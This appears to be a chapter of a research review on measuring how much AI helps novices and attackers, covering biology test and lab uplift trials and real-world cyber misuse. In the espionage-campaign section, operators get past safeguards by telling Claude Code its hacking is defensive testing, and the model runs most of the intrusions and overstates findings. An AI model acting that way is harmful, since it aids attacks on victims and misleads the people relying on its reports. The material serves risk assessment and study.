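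Strict scoring also lowers the baseline and enlarges the ratio. On the three select-all sets, people got credit for a question only if they classified every statement correctly. Suppose a question has five statements and a person has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is about 55 per cent, they will get 5 per cent of questions right, and if it is about 77 per cent, they will get 27 per cent right. Those results are close to the actual virology scores, so a fivefold rise in the score could come from a much smaller improvement in judging statements. The improvement is still real, and novices with AI also did better when Zhang and colleagues counted how many changes each answer would need to become correct.

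A safety threshold defined as a ratio has the same problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's expert uplift trials in biology gave a ratio of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below a threshold of 2 set in advance. If a control group scored 30 per cent, people with AI would reach the threshold at 60 per cent, but if it scored 55 per cent, they could not reach it, because they would need 110 per cent.

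### Novices with AI compared with experts

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. The table lists scores by task set, with a dash where the paper's text gives no figure.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
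| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on the three sets where the table shows expert scores. The control group's scores barely rose as they worked, so extra time alone did little for novices, but it might have helped experts more. The study also had no group of experts with AI, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or raises both groups' scores.

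The differences between novices and experts are also small given how little data there is. The novices' score of 27.7 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test is based on at most 120 answers, all from the same ten people. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 20 to 36 per cent, which includes the experts' 22.2. The novices' deficit in molecular biology could also be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that novices with AI and plenty of time did about as well on these questions as experts with little time. This is still a large improvement for the novices, who scored 5 or 10 per cent without AI.

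AI didn't help on every test. On Long-Form Virology, people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because they gave everybody the key scientific paper, which removed the need to search for it. On one of the three ABC-Bench tasks, both groups scored zero, a floor effect that also hid any uplift on RAND's harder attack chains. On another ABC-Bench task, AI raised the average score from 17 to 78 per cent.

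### Where the models did better alone

On most task sets, the best model working alone outscored novices who had AI. The operator contribution was about −24 points in molecular biology and −18 points on LAB-Bench, apparently relative to the best model on each set. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, it was almost exactly zero relative to the average model.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat the best model by about 7 points and the average model by 17. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model may be more valuable on open-ended problems. However, a few participants found some of these questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for this set early. The novices could also search the web, while the researchers gave the models each question in a single prompt. Some of the apparent human contribution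 may therefore have come from web search.

The Long-Form Virology scores aren't suitable for this comparison. Two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The models also didn't receive the scientific paper that the human participants had. The participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section, so the researchers used different criteria to grade people and models on that part.

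### Why people scored lower than the models they used

The models' lead has several possible causes, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test them separately. A person may give the model too little information, fail to recognise a correct answer, overrule the model, or rely on a weaker model when a better one is available. The questions may also suit models unusually well.

A medical study shows how to separate two of these causes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of illnesses and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73 per cent of their conversations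 with participants. Some correct answers never came up because people left out symptoms or the model misinterpreted what they wrote, and people didn't use some of the correct answers they were given.

People in that study were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 34 per cent of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39 per cent of those participants finally listed. Unlike Zhang's novices, participants using AI did worse at naming conditions than people without it. The operator contribution can therefore be negative whether uplift is positive or negative.

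Missing information probably mattered less in the biology study, because each participant had the complete question in writing. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify participants' notes. By its classification, participants asked for a direct answer in about 81 per cent of cases, much like the hacking competitors who pasted in whole challenges. Failure to recognise correct answers is a more likely cause. In about half of cases, participants expressed doubt in their notes about which model to believe. When participants with AI said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

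Access to several models doesn't help much if the user can't tell which one is right. If three models score 50, 40 and 30 per cent, someone who picks among their answers at random will average 40 per cent. The participants' near-tie with the average model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would fit this explanation. Comparing participants with the best model is also somewhat unfair, because they couldn't know in advance which model that was.

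Overruling the model can help or hurt, depending on how good the model is. Let *A* be the model's success rate, *r* the share of its correct answers that a person wrongly rejects, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects. Then:

HA = *A*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *A*)*c*

Operator contribution = (1 − *A*)*c* − *A* × *r*

Suppose users reject 20 per cent of a model's correct answers and fix 5 per cent of its wrong ones. They raise accuracy by 2.5 percentage points if the model is right 10 per cent of the time, but lower it by 7.5 points if the model is right half the time. The two effects cancel out when the model is right 20 per cent of the time. As models improve, users have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to reject, so the operator contribution can fall even if users behave as before.

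*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar pattern with school and college questions. On mathematics, people using GPT-4o, the stronger of two models, did worse than GPT-4o alone. Results with the weaker model didn't drop in the same way, partly because users sometimes caught its mistakes. Across all subjects, the two models were 25 points apart alone but 5 to 9 points apart when people used them.

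Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This fits the idea that overruling the models lowered scores, but people may also have deferred more on questions where the model was obviously right. The researchers logged most of the participants' requests to the models, so they could find out where participants lost points by checking how often a correct answer appeared in a conversation and how often the person then submitted it.

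The kind of test may also explain part of the gap. Benchmark questions contain all the necessary facts and have fixed answers, which removes work that a person might otherwise contribute, such as noticing what is relevant. Motivation may also matter, since most participants on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Chang and colleagues paid participants a bonus for each correct answer and they still fell short of GPT-4o.

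### How much trouble the safeguards caused

According to the paper's abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. This overstates what they said. The figure is the share of cases in which the language model found no complaint about safeguards in participants' notes. The researchers had asked participants to describe times when the AI was unhelpful or frustrating, but hadn't asked specifically about refusals, so some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

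The percentage can't be a share of 57 different people either, because the same table gives 98.5 per cent for the control group, which is impossible with 57 or fewer people. The percentages for people with AI all fit a total of 77, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once, perhaps once for each task set. If so, 8 of 77 records mentioned trouble with safeguards.

Safeguards probably weren't a major obstacle for novices who could switch between several models, since AI improved their scores on most task sets. But two models refused most or all of the Long-Form Virology requests, so some safeguards worked on a sensitive problem.

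### What written answers leave out

A correct answer to a troubleshooting question doesn't show that a person could carry out the work. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, suitable equipment and the ability to notice problems that a written question would describe in advance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift on written tests with uplift in laboratories, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a physical laboratory trial, found that AI did not significantly improve novices' completion of the main sequence of tasks.

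Ability on written tasks could still matter if someone else does the physical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both studies, notes that neither tested a novice who plans an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out.

Asking novices for a complete plan is closer to that situation than asking them multiple-choice questions, but such tests need a suitable control group. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for a dangerous biological task using either the company's Beam model or a competing model, Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, citing the small sample and one extreme result. Those are reasons to call the result uncertain, and the trial couldn't have measured uplift anyway because both groups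 used AI.

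## A laboratory trial with novices and the later analysis of their AI conversations

Active Site, a research non-profit, tested physical laboratory work, whereas the biology problems in the previous study could all be solved at a computer. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and let about half of them use AI. Of the people with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

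Active Site published these results in February 2026. In November, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio studied the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where they had failed. On one task, many had made a wrong choice at a computer, so the trial did not fairly test their skill at the laboratory bench.

### How the trial worked

By early 2025, AI models had begun to outscore biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). Nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge to get results in a laboratory.

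Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. None had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques, though about half came from biological subjects. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask anyone for help or study the tasks between sessions.

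The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available partway through the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals probably mattered less than in RAND's hacking trial. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

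As *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* explains, the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. This kept them from trying several outcomes and reporting the most striking one. Two coordinators collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them together, so the scientists who judged them didn't know which came from people with AI. After the trial, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one.

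The trial had five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus, and a measurement task. The materials were low-risk. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

### Completion and partial progress

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. The table combines the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the intervals from the trial paper.

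| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% | +4 points | −9 to 17 |
| First core task | 55% | 69% | +14 points | −2 to 28 |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% | −3 points | −15 to 9 |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% | +6 points | −5 to 18 |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% | +4 points | −6 to 13 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point | −10 to 7 |

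The clearest sign of uplift was on the first core task, where the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold. This came from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and gives a lower p-value than a two-sided test when the result is in the expected direction. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (80 against 63 per cent) and statistically significant. But attendance could depend on how well the work was going, so comparing everyone assigned to each group is more reliable.

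People with AI also completed the first core task about six days sooner on average, with an interval of one to 11 days. This average includes people who never finished, counting their time up to the end of the trial, so it avoids the main weakness of RAND's speed figures, which left out everyone who failed.

To measure partial progress, the researchers divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. For every step except final completion of the second core task, the share of participants who reached it was higher in the AI group. The steps weren't independent, because the same people took part in every task and anyone who reached a late step had already passed the earlier ones. A few capable people in the AI group could therefore have raised its results on many steps at once. If the steps had been independent and AI had no effect, a result at least this lopsided in AI's favour would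 occur about once in 180,000 trials, but the overlap between steps makes such a result more likely than that.

A statistical model of how far people got on each task put the probability that AI had helped at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, which is moderate evidence of a benefit. The choice of steps also made some difference. For the third core task, the researchers had registered an intermediate milestone in advance, and the two groups reached it at almost the same rate (13.0 per cent with AI and 13.2 without). The 22 steps include an easier milestone instead, on which the AI group did better.

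### How much uplift the trial rules out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two more completions could have changed the direction of the result. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the AI group's completion rate would have been 7.8 per cent, higher than the control group's.

Before the trial, the researchers expected completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, a gain of about 22 percentage points. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, a gain of 15 points. The upper end of the trial's interval is about 7 points, so the trial is strong evidence against gains as large as those forecast under these conditions.

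The same forecasts imply that AI roughly doubles the completion rate, with ratios of 2.15 and 2.25. The measured ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both predictions. The trial therefore contradicts the predicted gain in percentage points but does not rule out the predicted doubling, because far fewer people succeeded without AI than predicted. The researchers later calculated that they'd had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

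They then fitted a model to the results of all five tasks. The model treats the tasks as related, so results on one inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in ability between people. For a new task of a similar kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true ratio lies in that range. The interval for the observed completion of the core tasks has the same upper limit, but this is a coincidence, because the model's estimate is for a typical single task.

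If 10 per cent of novices could complete some task without AI, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that 14 per cent could with it. The interval runs from about 7 to 26 per cent, so AI might have reduced success slightly, made no difference or more than doubled it, although the probability under the model that it helped is about 86 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it uses only five tasks to predict the effect on a sixth. The estimate is a reasonable summary of the data, but it is weaker evidence than the result for the outcome they had registered in advance.

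The figure also covers only one task, and producing a virus takes several. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9 (1.42³). The model's estimate for the trial's core sequence is much lower, at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, probably in part because the AI group did slightly worse on the second core task.

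This evidence makes a very large benefit from the models of 2025 unlikely. For a sense of scale, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. A fivefold uplift is well outside the trial's interval for a typical task. But that interval applies to novices with four hours of AI training, using general chatbots for 156 hours, and the trial's researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

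### Where the second core task went wrong

One explanation for the low success rates is that participants may have lacked tacit skill, the hard-to-describe know-how that people gain through practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they valued being shown how to do things.

The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation neatly. AI seemed to help most on the first core task, which depended heavily on practical skill. The second began with choosing suitable materials from the list and a method for combining them, which people could do entirely at a computer. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that AI would raise success on this task from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent, the largest gain they assumed for any core task. The actual rates were 18 per cent without AI and 16 per cent with it.

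In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the AI group's conversations and notebooks. Of the 77 people in that group, 60 had requested materials for the task, and according to the original analysis, 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it looked as though most of the others had known what to do but failed to carry it out in the lab.

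The original analysis counted too many people as correct. Many had requested several alternatives, and they passed this step if the right materials were among them. Someone who ordered everything on the list would have passed without making a choice. Rodriguez and colleagues instead used people's notebooks to check which materials they had used in their last attempt. Of these people, 27 had used an unsuitable combination and another four had used suitable materials with the wrong method, which left 29 with a workable plan.

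| People with AI who requested materials | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Workable plan, but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |
| Success rate among people with a workable plan | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

In the original count, 44 of the 48 failures happened after people had chosen the right materials. In the recount, 31 of the 48 people who failed had an unworkable plan in their last attempt, so that attempt would have failed even with perfect technique. The recount doesn't show how many of these 31 plans came from the AI. Some participants may have misunderstood or rejected good advice, or left out information the model needed.

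Bad advice was clearly part of the problem, though. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The trial paper had also reported that the models frequently made mistakes on this task. It found that the AI group requested its first materials sooner but wasn't more likely to request the right ones. Before the reanalysis appeared, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quoted Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, describing answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The reanalysis adds an estimate of how many participants were working from a bad plan.

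An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found the same problem with equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound often told people to press a red button on devices that didn't have one. Without seeing the AI's instructions, an observer might have blamed a novice's struggles with a machine on a lack of practical skill.

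### Why 41 per cent is not the effect of better advice

The 29 people with a workable plan for the second core task weren't a random sample of the novices, so their 41 per cent success rate doesn't show that 41 per cent of all novices would complete the task if an AI gave them the right plan. They may have been more careful, more persistent or better at biology, which would also have helped them at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed even with a workable plan, and they describe the success rate for the practical part as possibly "as high as 41%".

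The table shows what might have happened if all 60 people had worked from a good plan. The rows differ only in the success rate assumed for the 31 people who actually had a bad plan.

| Assumed success rate of the 31 | Successes among all 60 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 20% |
| 21% (half that of the 29) | about 18 | 31% |
| 41% (the same as the 29) | about 25 | 41% |
| 100% | 43 | 72% |

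The first and last rows are extremes that nobody would expect, but we can't tell from the data which of the values between them is right. The 41 per cent is also imprecise, because it comes from only 29 people. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 26 to 59 per cent.

Using the last attempt may also have made the practical work look easier than it was. If someone started with the right materials, failed because of poor technique, blamed the plan and switched to a wrong one, the recount would classify them as having made a bad choice. If five of the 27 people with unsuitable materials had done this, counting them among those with suitable materials would lower the 41 per cent to 35 per cent (12 of 34).

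On the favourable assumption that good plans would have produced 25 successes, about a third of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task, substantially more than the control group's 18 per cent. The main outcome would have improved less, because only 14 people with AI completed the third core task. If nothing else had changed, at most those 14 (18 per cent) could have completed all three. People who spent less time on the second task might have done better on the third, but there is no way to tell from these data.

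Researchers could measure the practical part separately by giving a randomly chosen group the correct plan and seeing how many succeed. The Los Alamos study recommends a related design, in which people attempt every segment of a procedure even if they failed the one before. Its results show why such a study needs more than a handful of participants. Three of five people with AI and one of five without it finished on their first attempt. The paper reports that three of the five without AI had finished after a second attempt, but its counts add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

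### Putting old questions to new models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse. They conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. That is plausible, especially for the second core task, where a mistake in the advice could ruin weeks of practical work.

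A new trial would be slow and expensive. Participants in the original trial spent a total of about 23,000 hours in the laboratory. Active Site intends to repeat it, but several generations of models may appear between trials. Researchers can update part of the result less expensively by replaying participants' questions from the recorded conversations to a newer model.

To do this, they would send the new model each question several times, since its answers can vary, along with any files and earlier messages that the original model had received. Experts would then grade the old and new answers without knowing which model wrote them. Because both models get the same questions, differences between participants can't explain a difference in answer quality. If the old model is still available, running it again would also show how much of the difference is due to chance.

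Replays could also show how much bad advice is due to the model and how much to the novice's question. Suppose an expert rewrites each question to add the missing details. In an invented example, a 2025 model gives good advice for 70 per cent of the rewritten questions and 30 per cent of the originals, while a 2026 model scores 90 and 80. The missing details lower the score by 40 percentage points with the old model and 10 with the new one. The new model does better on both sets, but it improves much more on the novices' original questions, because knowing what to ask now matters less.

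The laboratory trial had no AI-alone condition because a chatbot can't do bench work by itself, but researchers could run one for the choice of materials and method. They could give a model the complete instructions and list of materials, and record how often its plan would work. In the trial, 29 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials (48 per cent) had a workable plan in their last attempt. Subtracting the model's success rate from that 48 per cent would give the operator contribution for that choice. A success rate of 80 per cent for the 2025 models would mean that people had lost much of what the models could offer, while a rate of 40 per cent would mean that people had improved on them. To measure uplift on the same choice, researchers would also need to check the control group's notebooks in the same way.

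### What a replay cannot show

A replay measures the advice, not what a person would have done with it. People sometimes ignore correct answers, as many participants did in the medical study described in the previous section. In a simplified model, which leaves out people who succeed despite bad advice, the chance of success is:

*P* = *a* × *f* × *e*

Here *a* is the chance that the AI gives good advice, *f* is the chance that the person follows it, and *e* is the chance that they then carry out the work successfully. A replay can estimate only *a*.

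Suppose a new model raises *a* from 50 to 90 per cent, and *e* is 40 per cent. If people follow good advice 90 per cent of the time, their success rate rises from 18 to about 32 per cent. If they follow it only half the time, it rises from 10 to 18 per cent. The replay gives the same result in both cases, but the actual gain is 14 percentage points in the first and 8 in the second. The new model could also change the other two factors. Better explanations might make people more willing to follow the advice and more able to carry it out. But if more people reached the bench with a good plan, the additional ones might be less skilled, which would lower the average *e*.

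Replays also become less realistic as a conversation goes on. A participant's first question doesn't depend on anything the AI has written, but the tenth may be about a mistake in the ninth answer. A better model wouldn't have made that mistake, so the person would have asked something else. Replaying only first questions avoids the problem but leaves out most of the troubleshooting. Replaying the whole conversation, mistakes included, is a different but useful test of whether the new model can help someone the old one misled.

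The recordings also contain only the questions people chose to ask. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them. Some may have stopped asking questions that a 2025 model answered badly but a newer one would have answered well. In the trial, people who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to complete the first core task. More use could still have helped if the people who were struggling asked more questions.

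Researchers could fill part of this gap without a laboratory. They could recruit new novices, give them the second core task's instructions, randomly assign them to a 2025 or a 2026 model, and record which plan they chose. If the newer model raised the share of workable plans from 48 to 75 per cent, about 50 people per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would measure how often novices obtain good advice and follow it, but finding out how many could then do the practical work would still require a laboratory.

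## From test results to real attackers

In most studies so far, researchers chose the tasks and supplied the AI. Real attackers choose their own targets and tools, can abandon one victim for an easier one, and risk arrest. Most evidence about what they do with AI comes from companies that look for misuse of their own products and from researchers who read criminals' forums. This evidence is only a rough check on the experiments, because nobody randomly assigns attackers to work with or without AI.

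### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and, according to Anthropic, broke into a handful of them. It connected Claude Code to standard security tools and told the model that the work was defensive testing for legitimate firms.

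Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords inside a network, and the final choice of data to take. Claude worked alone for long periods between these decisions. In one sequence, from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator worked for five to 20 minutes.

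Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 per cent figure from the volume, speed and pattern of requests. At the peak, Claude received several requests a second, too many for a person to have typed. This is good evidence that software ran much of the attack without a person at each step, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage, because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of tactical work or explain how it counted. The choice of unit can greatly change the percentage, as the following invented campaign shows.

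| What is counted | AI | People | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands carried out | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |
| Hours during the attack | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Hours including building the software | 40 | 160 | 20% |

If the longest reviews went with the longest runs, the operator's minutes make up about 3 to 5 per cent of the combined time in Anthropic's two sequences, well below its figure of 10 to 20 per cent for the whole campaign. The remaining human work may have been tasks such as choosing targets, but Anthropic doesn't say.

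Critics objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that security firms usually release so that others can look for the same attackers. Those traces would have helped outsiders confirm the attacks, but checking the percentage would require the session logs and a rule for what to count.

The operator contribution depends on results, so even an exact figure for the operators' share of the work would not measure it. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings. It reported having passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Spending five minutes rejecting a false result may save an attack that would otherwise have failed, so the operators could have been essential even if they did only a tenth of the work.

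The case also doesn't provide a figure for uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group could have broken into without AI. A well-funded state group might have succeeded against the same targets with more staff or more time. The case does show that by 2025 an agent could do much of the hands-on work in real intrusions. At about the same time, people using chatbots in RAND's trial were failing to finish its harder attack chains. The two results are compatible, because GTG-1002 had professional operators and had built software that let the model act on its own.

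Anthropic compares the campaign with its own evaluations, in which hacking capabilities had doubled in six months. The campaign fits that trend, but it would also fit a slower one, so it is a weak test of the evaluations.

### A year of banned accounts

A single case can't show what most attackers do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attack techniques under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection.

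Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Two-thirds (560 accounts) used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 was therefore unusual because it used an agent for most of an attack.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without having to become more skilled, though they say better detection may have contributed to the rise.

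Selection alone could produce a rise of that size. The 832 accounts are the ones Anthropic had documented in enough detail to classify. Suppose 2,000 lower-risk and 400 higher-risk accounts are active in each half-year. In the first, investigators document 200 lower-risk accounts and 100 higher-risk ones, so the higher-risk share is 33 per cent. In the second, they concentrate on serious cases and document 100 lower-risk accounts and 128 higher-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises to 56 per cent, although the mix of active accounts hasn't changed.

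The techniques did shift in the direction Guru and colleagues describe. Searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9 per cent more common, and developing attack tools became 12 per cent less common. But these changes are modest and come from the same selected accounts.

The finding on skill could matter more. An attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28). Guru and colleagues take this to mean that skill is a poor guide to how much uplift a person gets from AI. But their score doesn't compare anyone's results with and without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift in the sense used here. Selection may also have weakened the correlation. Investigators might document skilled attackers because of their skill but unskilled ones only if their activity is alarming, which would make the unskilled accounts in the data look riskier than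 unskilled attackers in general.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because of the software it built to link the techniques. The catalogue has no category for such software. This is only one case, but it is consistent with evidence from competitions and the Stanford network that an agent's scaffold can matter as much as its model.

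### Why forums give a different impression

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied 97,895 discussion threads from underground forums and found few signs that AI had turned novices into capable attackers. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

Both can be right, because the two kinds of evidence leave out different people. A developer sees only the misuse it detects in its own product, and is most likely to investigate and publish the serious cases. Forum researchers see only what people choose to discuss. Beginners have a reason to ask for help when they are stuck, but criminals with a profitable method have an incentive not to share it, and state hacking groups are unlikely to post at all.

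The next table shows how much the two impressions could differ in an invented example where 1,000 novices try to use AI in an attack.

| | Succeed | Fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All novices who try | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Cases the developer documents | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Novices who post on forums | 2 | 300 | 0.7% |

Each source can overstate or understate AI's effect. Forum users also boast, and sellers exaggerate what their tools can do. A developer misses attackers who use another company's model or run a downloaded one on their own computers. Still, developers' cases are better evidence that something has happened at least once, and forums are better for judging whether it has become common. On that reading, AI had given some low-skilled people serious capabilities by early 2026 but had not yet changed what most of them could do.

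### Later evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the cases include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals.

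The cases can't establish that conclusion. Anthropic said they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found, the radio station WDBO reported. Such a collection will include lone criminals who achieve something remarkable, however rare they are. The undergraduates may also have been skilled programmers, so AI may not have replaced skill in their case. To test the conclusion, researchers would need to count both successful and failed attempts by state groups and lone criminals against similar targets, and compare their success rates.

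The break-ins by low-skilled attackers described earlier have the same limitation. Together, these reports support the experimental finding that an agent can do technical work its operator couldn't do alone.

For a better check, a developer could start by taking a random sample of the accounts its detection systems flag and reviewing each one the same way, whether or not it turns out to be interesting. Firms that investigate break-ins could add cases from the victims' side by recording the attacker's apparent skill and any evidence of AI use. These cases would include attackers whose AI provider never noticed them.

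### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

Companies and governments often can't wait for good field data, so some researchers estimate the harm from test results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of attack. These range from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four quantities:

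expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each step, as in RAND's attack chains. The modellers base the steps on the MITRE catalogue. They first use past incidents and expert review to estimate every quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They then ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests.

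The following example is simplified, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | × 1.3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of passing step 1 | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
| Chance of passing step 2 | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Chance of passing step 3 | 25% | 30% | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success (all three steps) | 5% | 9% | × 1.8 |
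| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | × 1.1 |
| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $38.6 million | × 3.9 |

The expected harm nearly quadruples, even though no single quantity doubles. Errors also multiply, so if the experts overestimated each of the four main quantities by 30 per cent, the total would be almost three times too high.

Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for each one. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. One gave a value that was a third of the no-AI figure, apparently having overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer however difficult the test task was.

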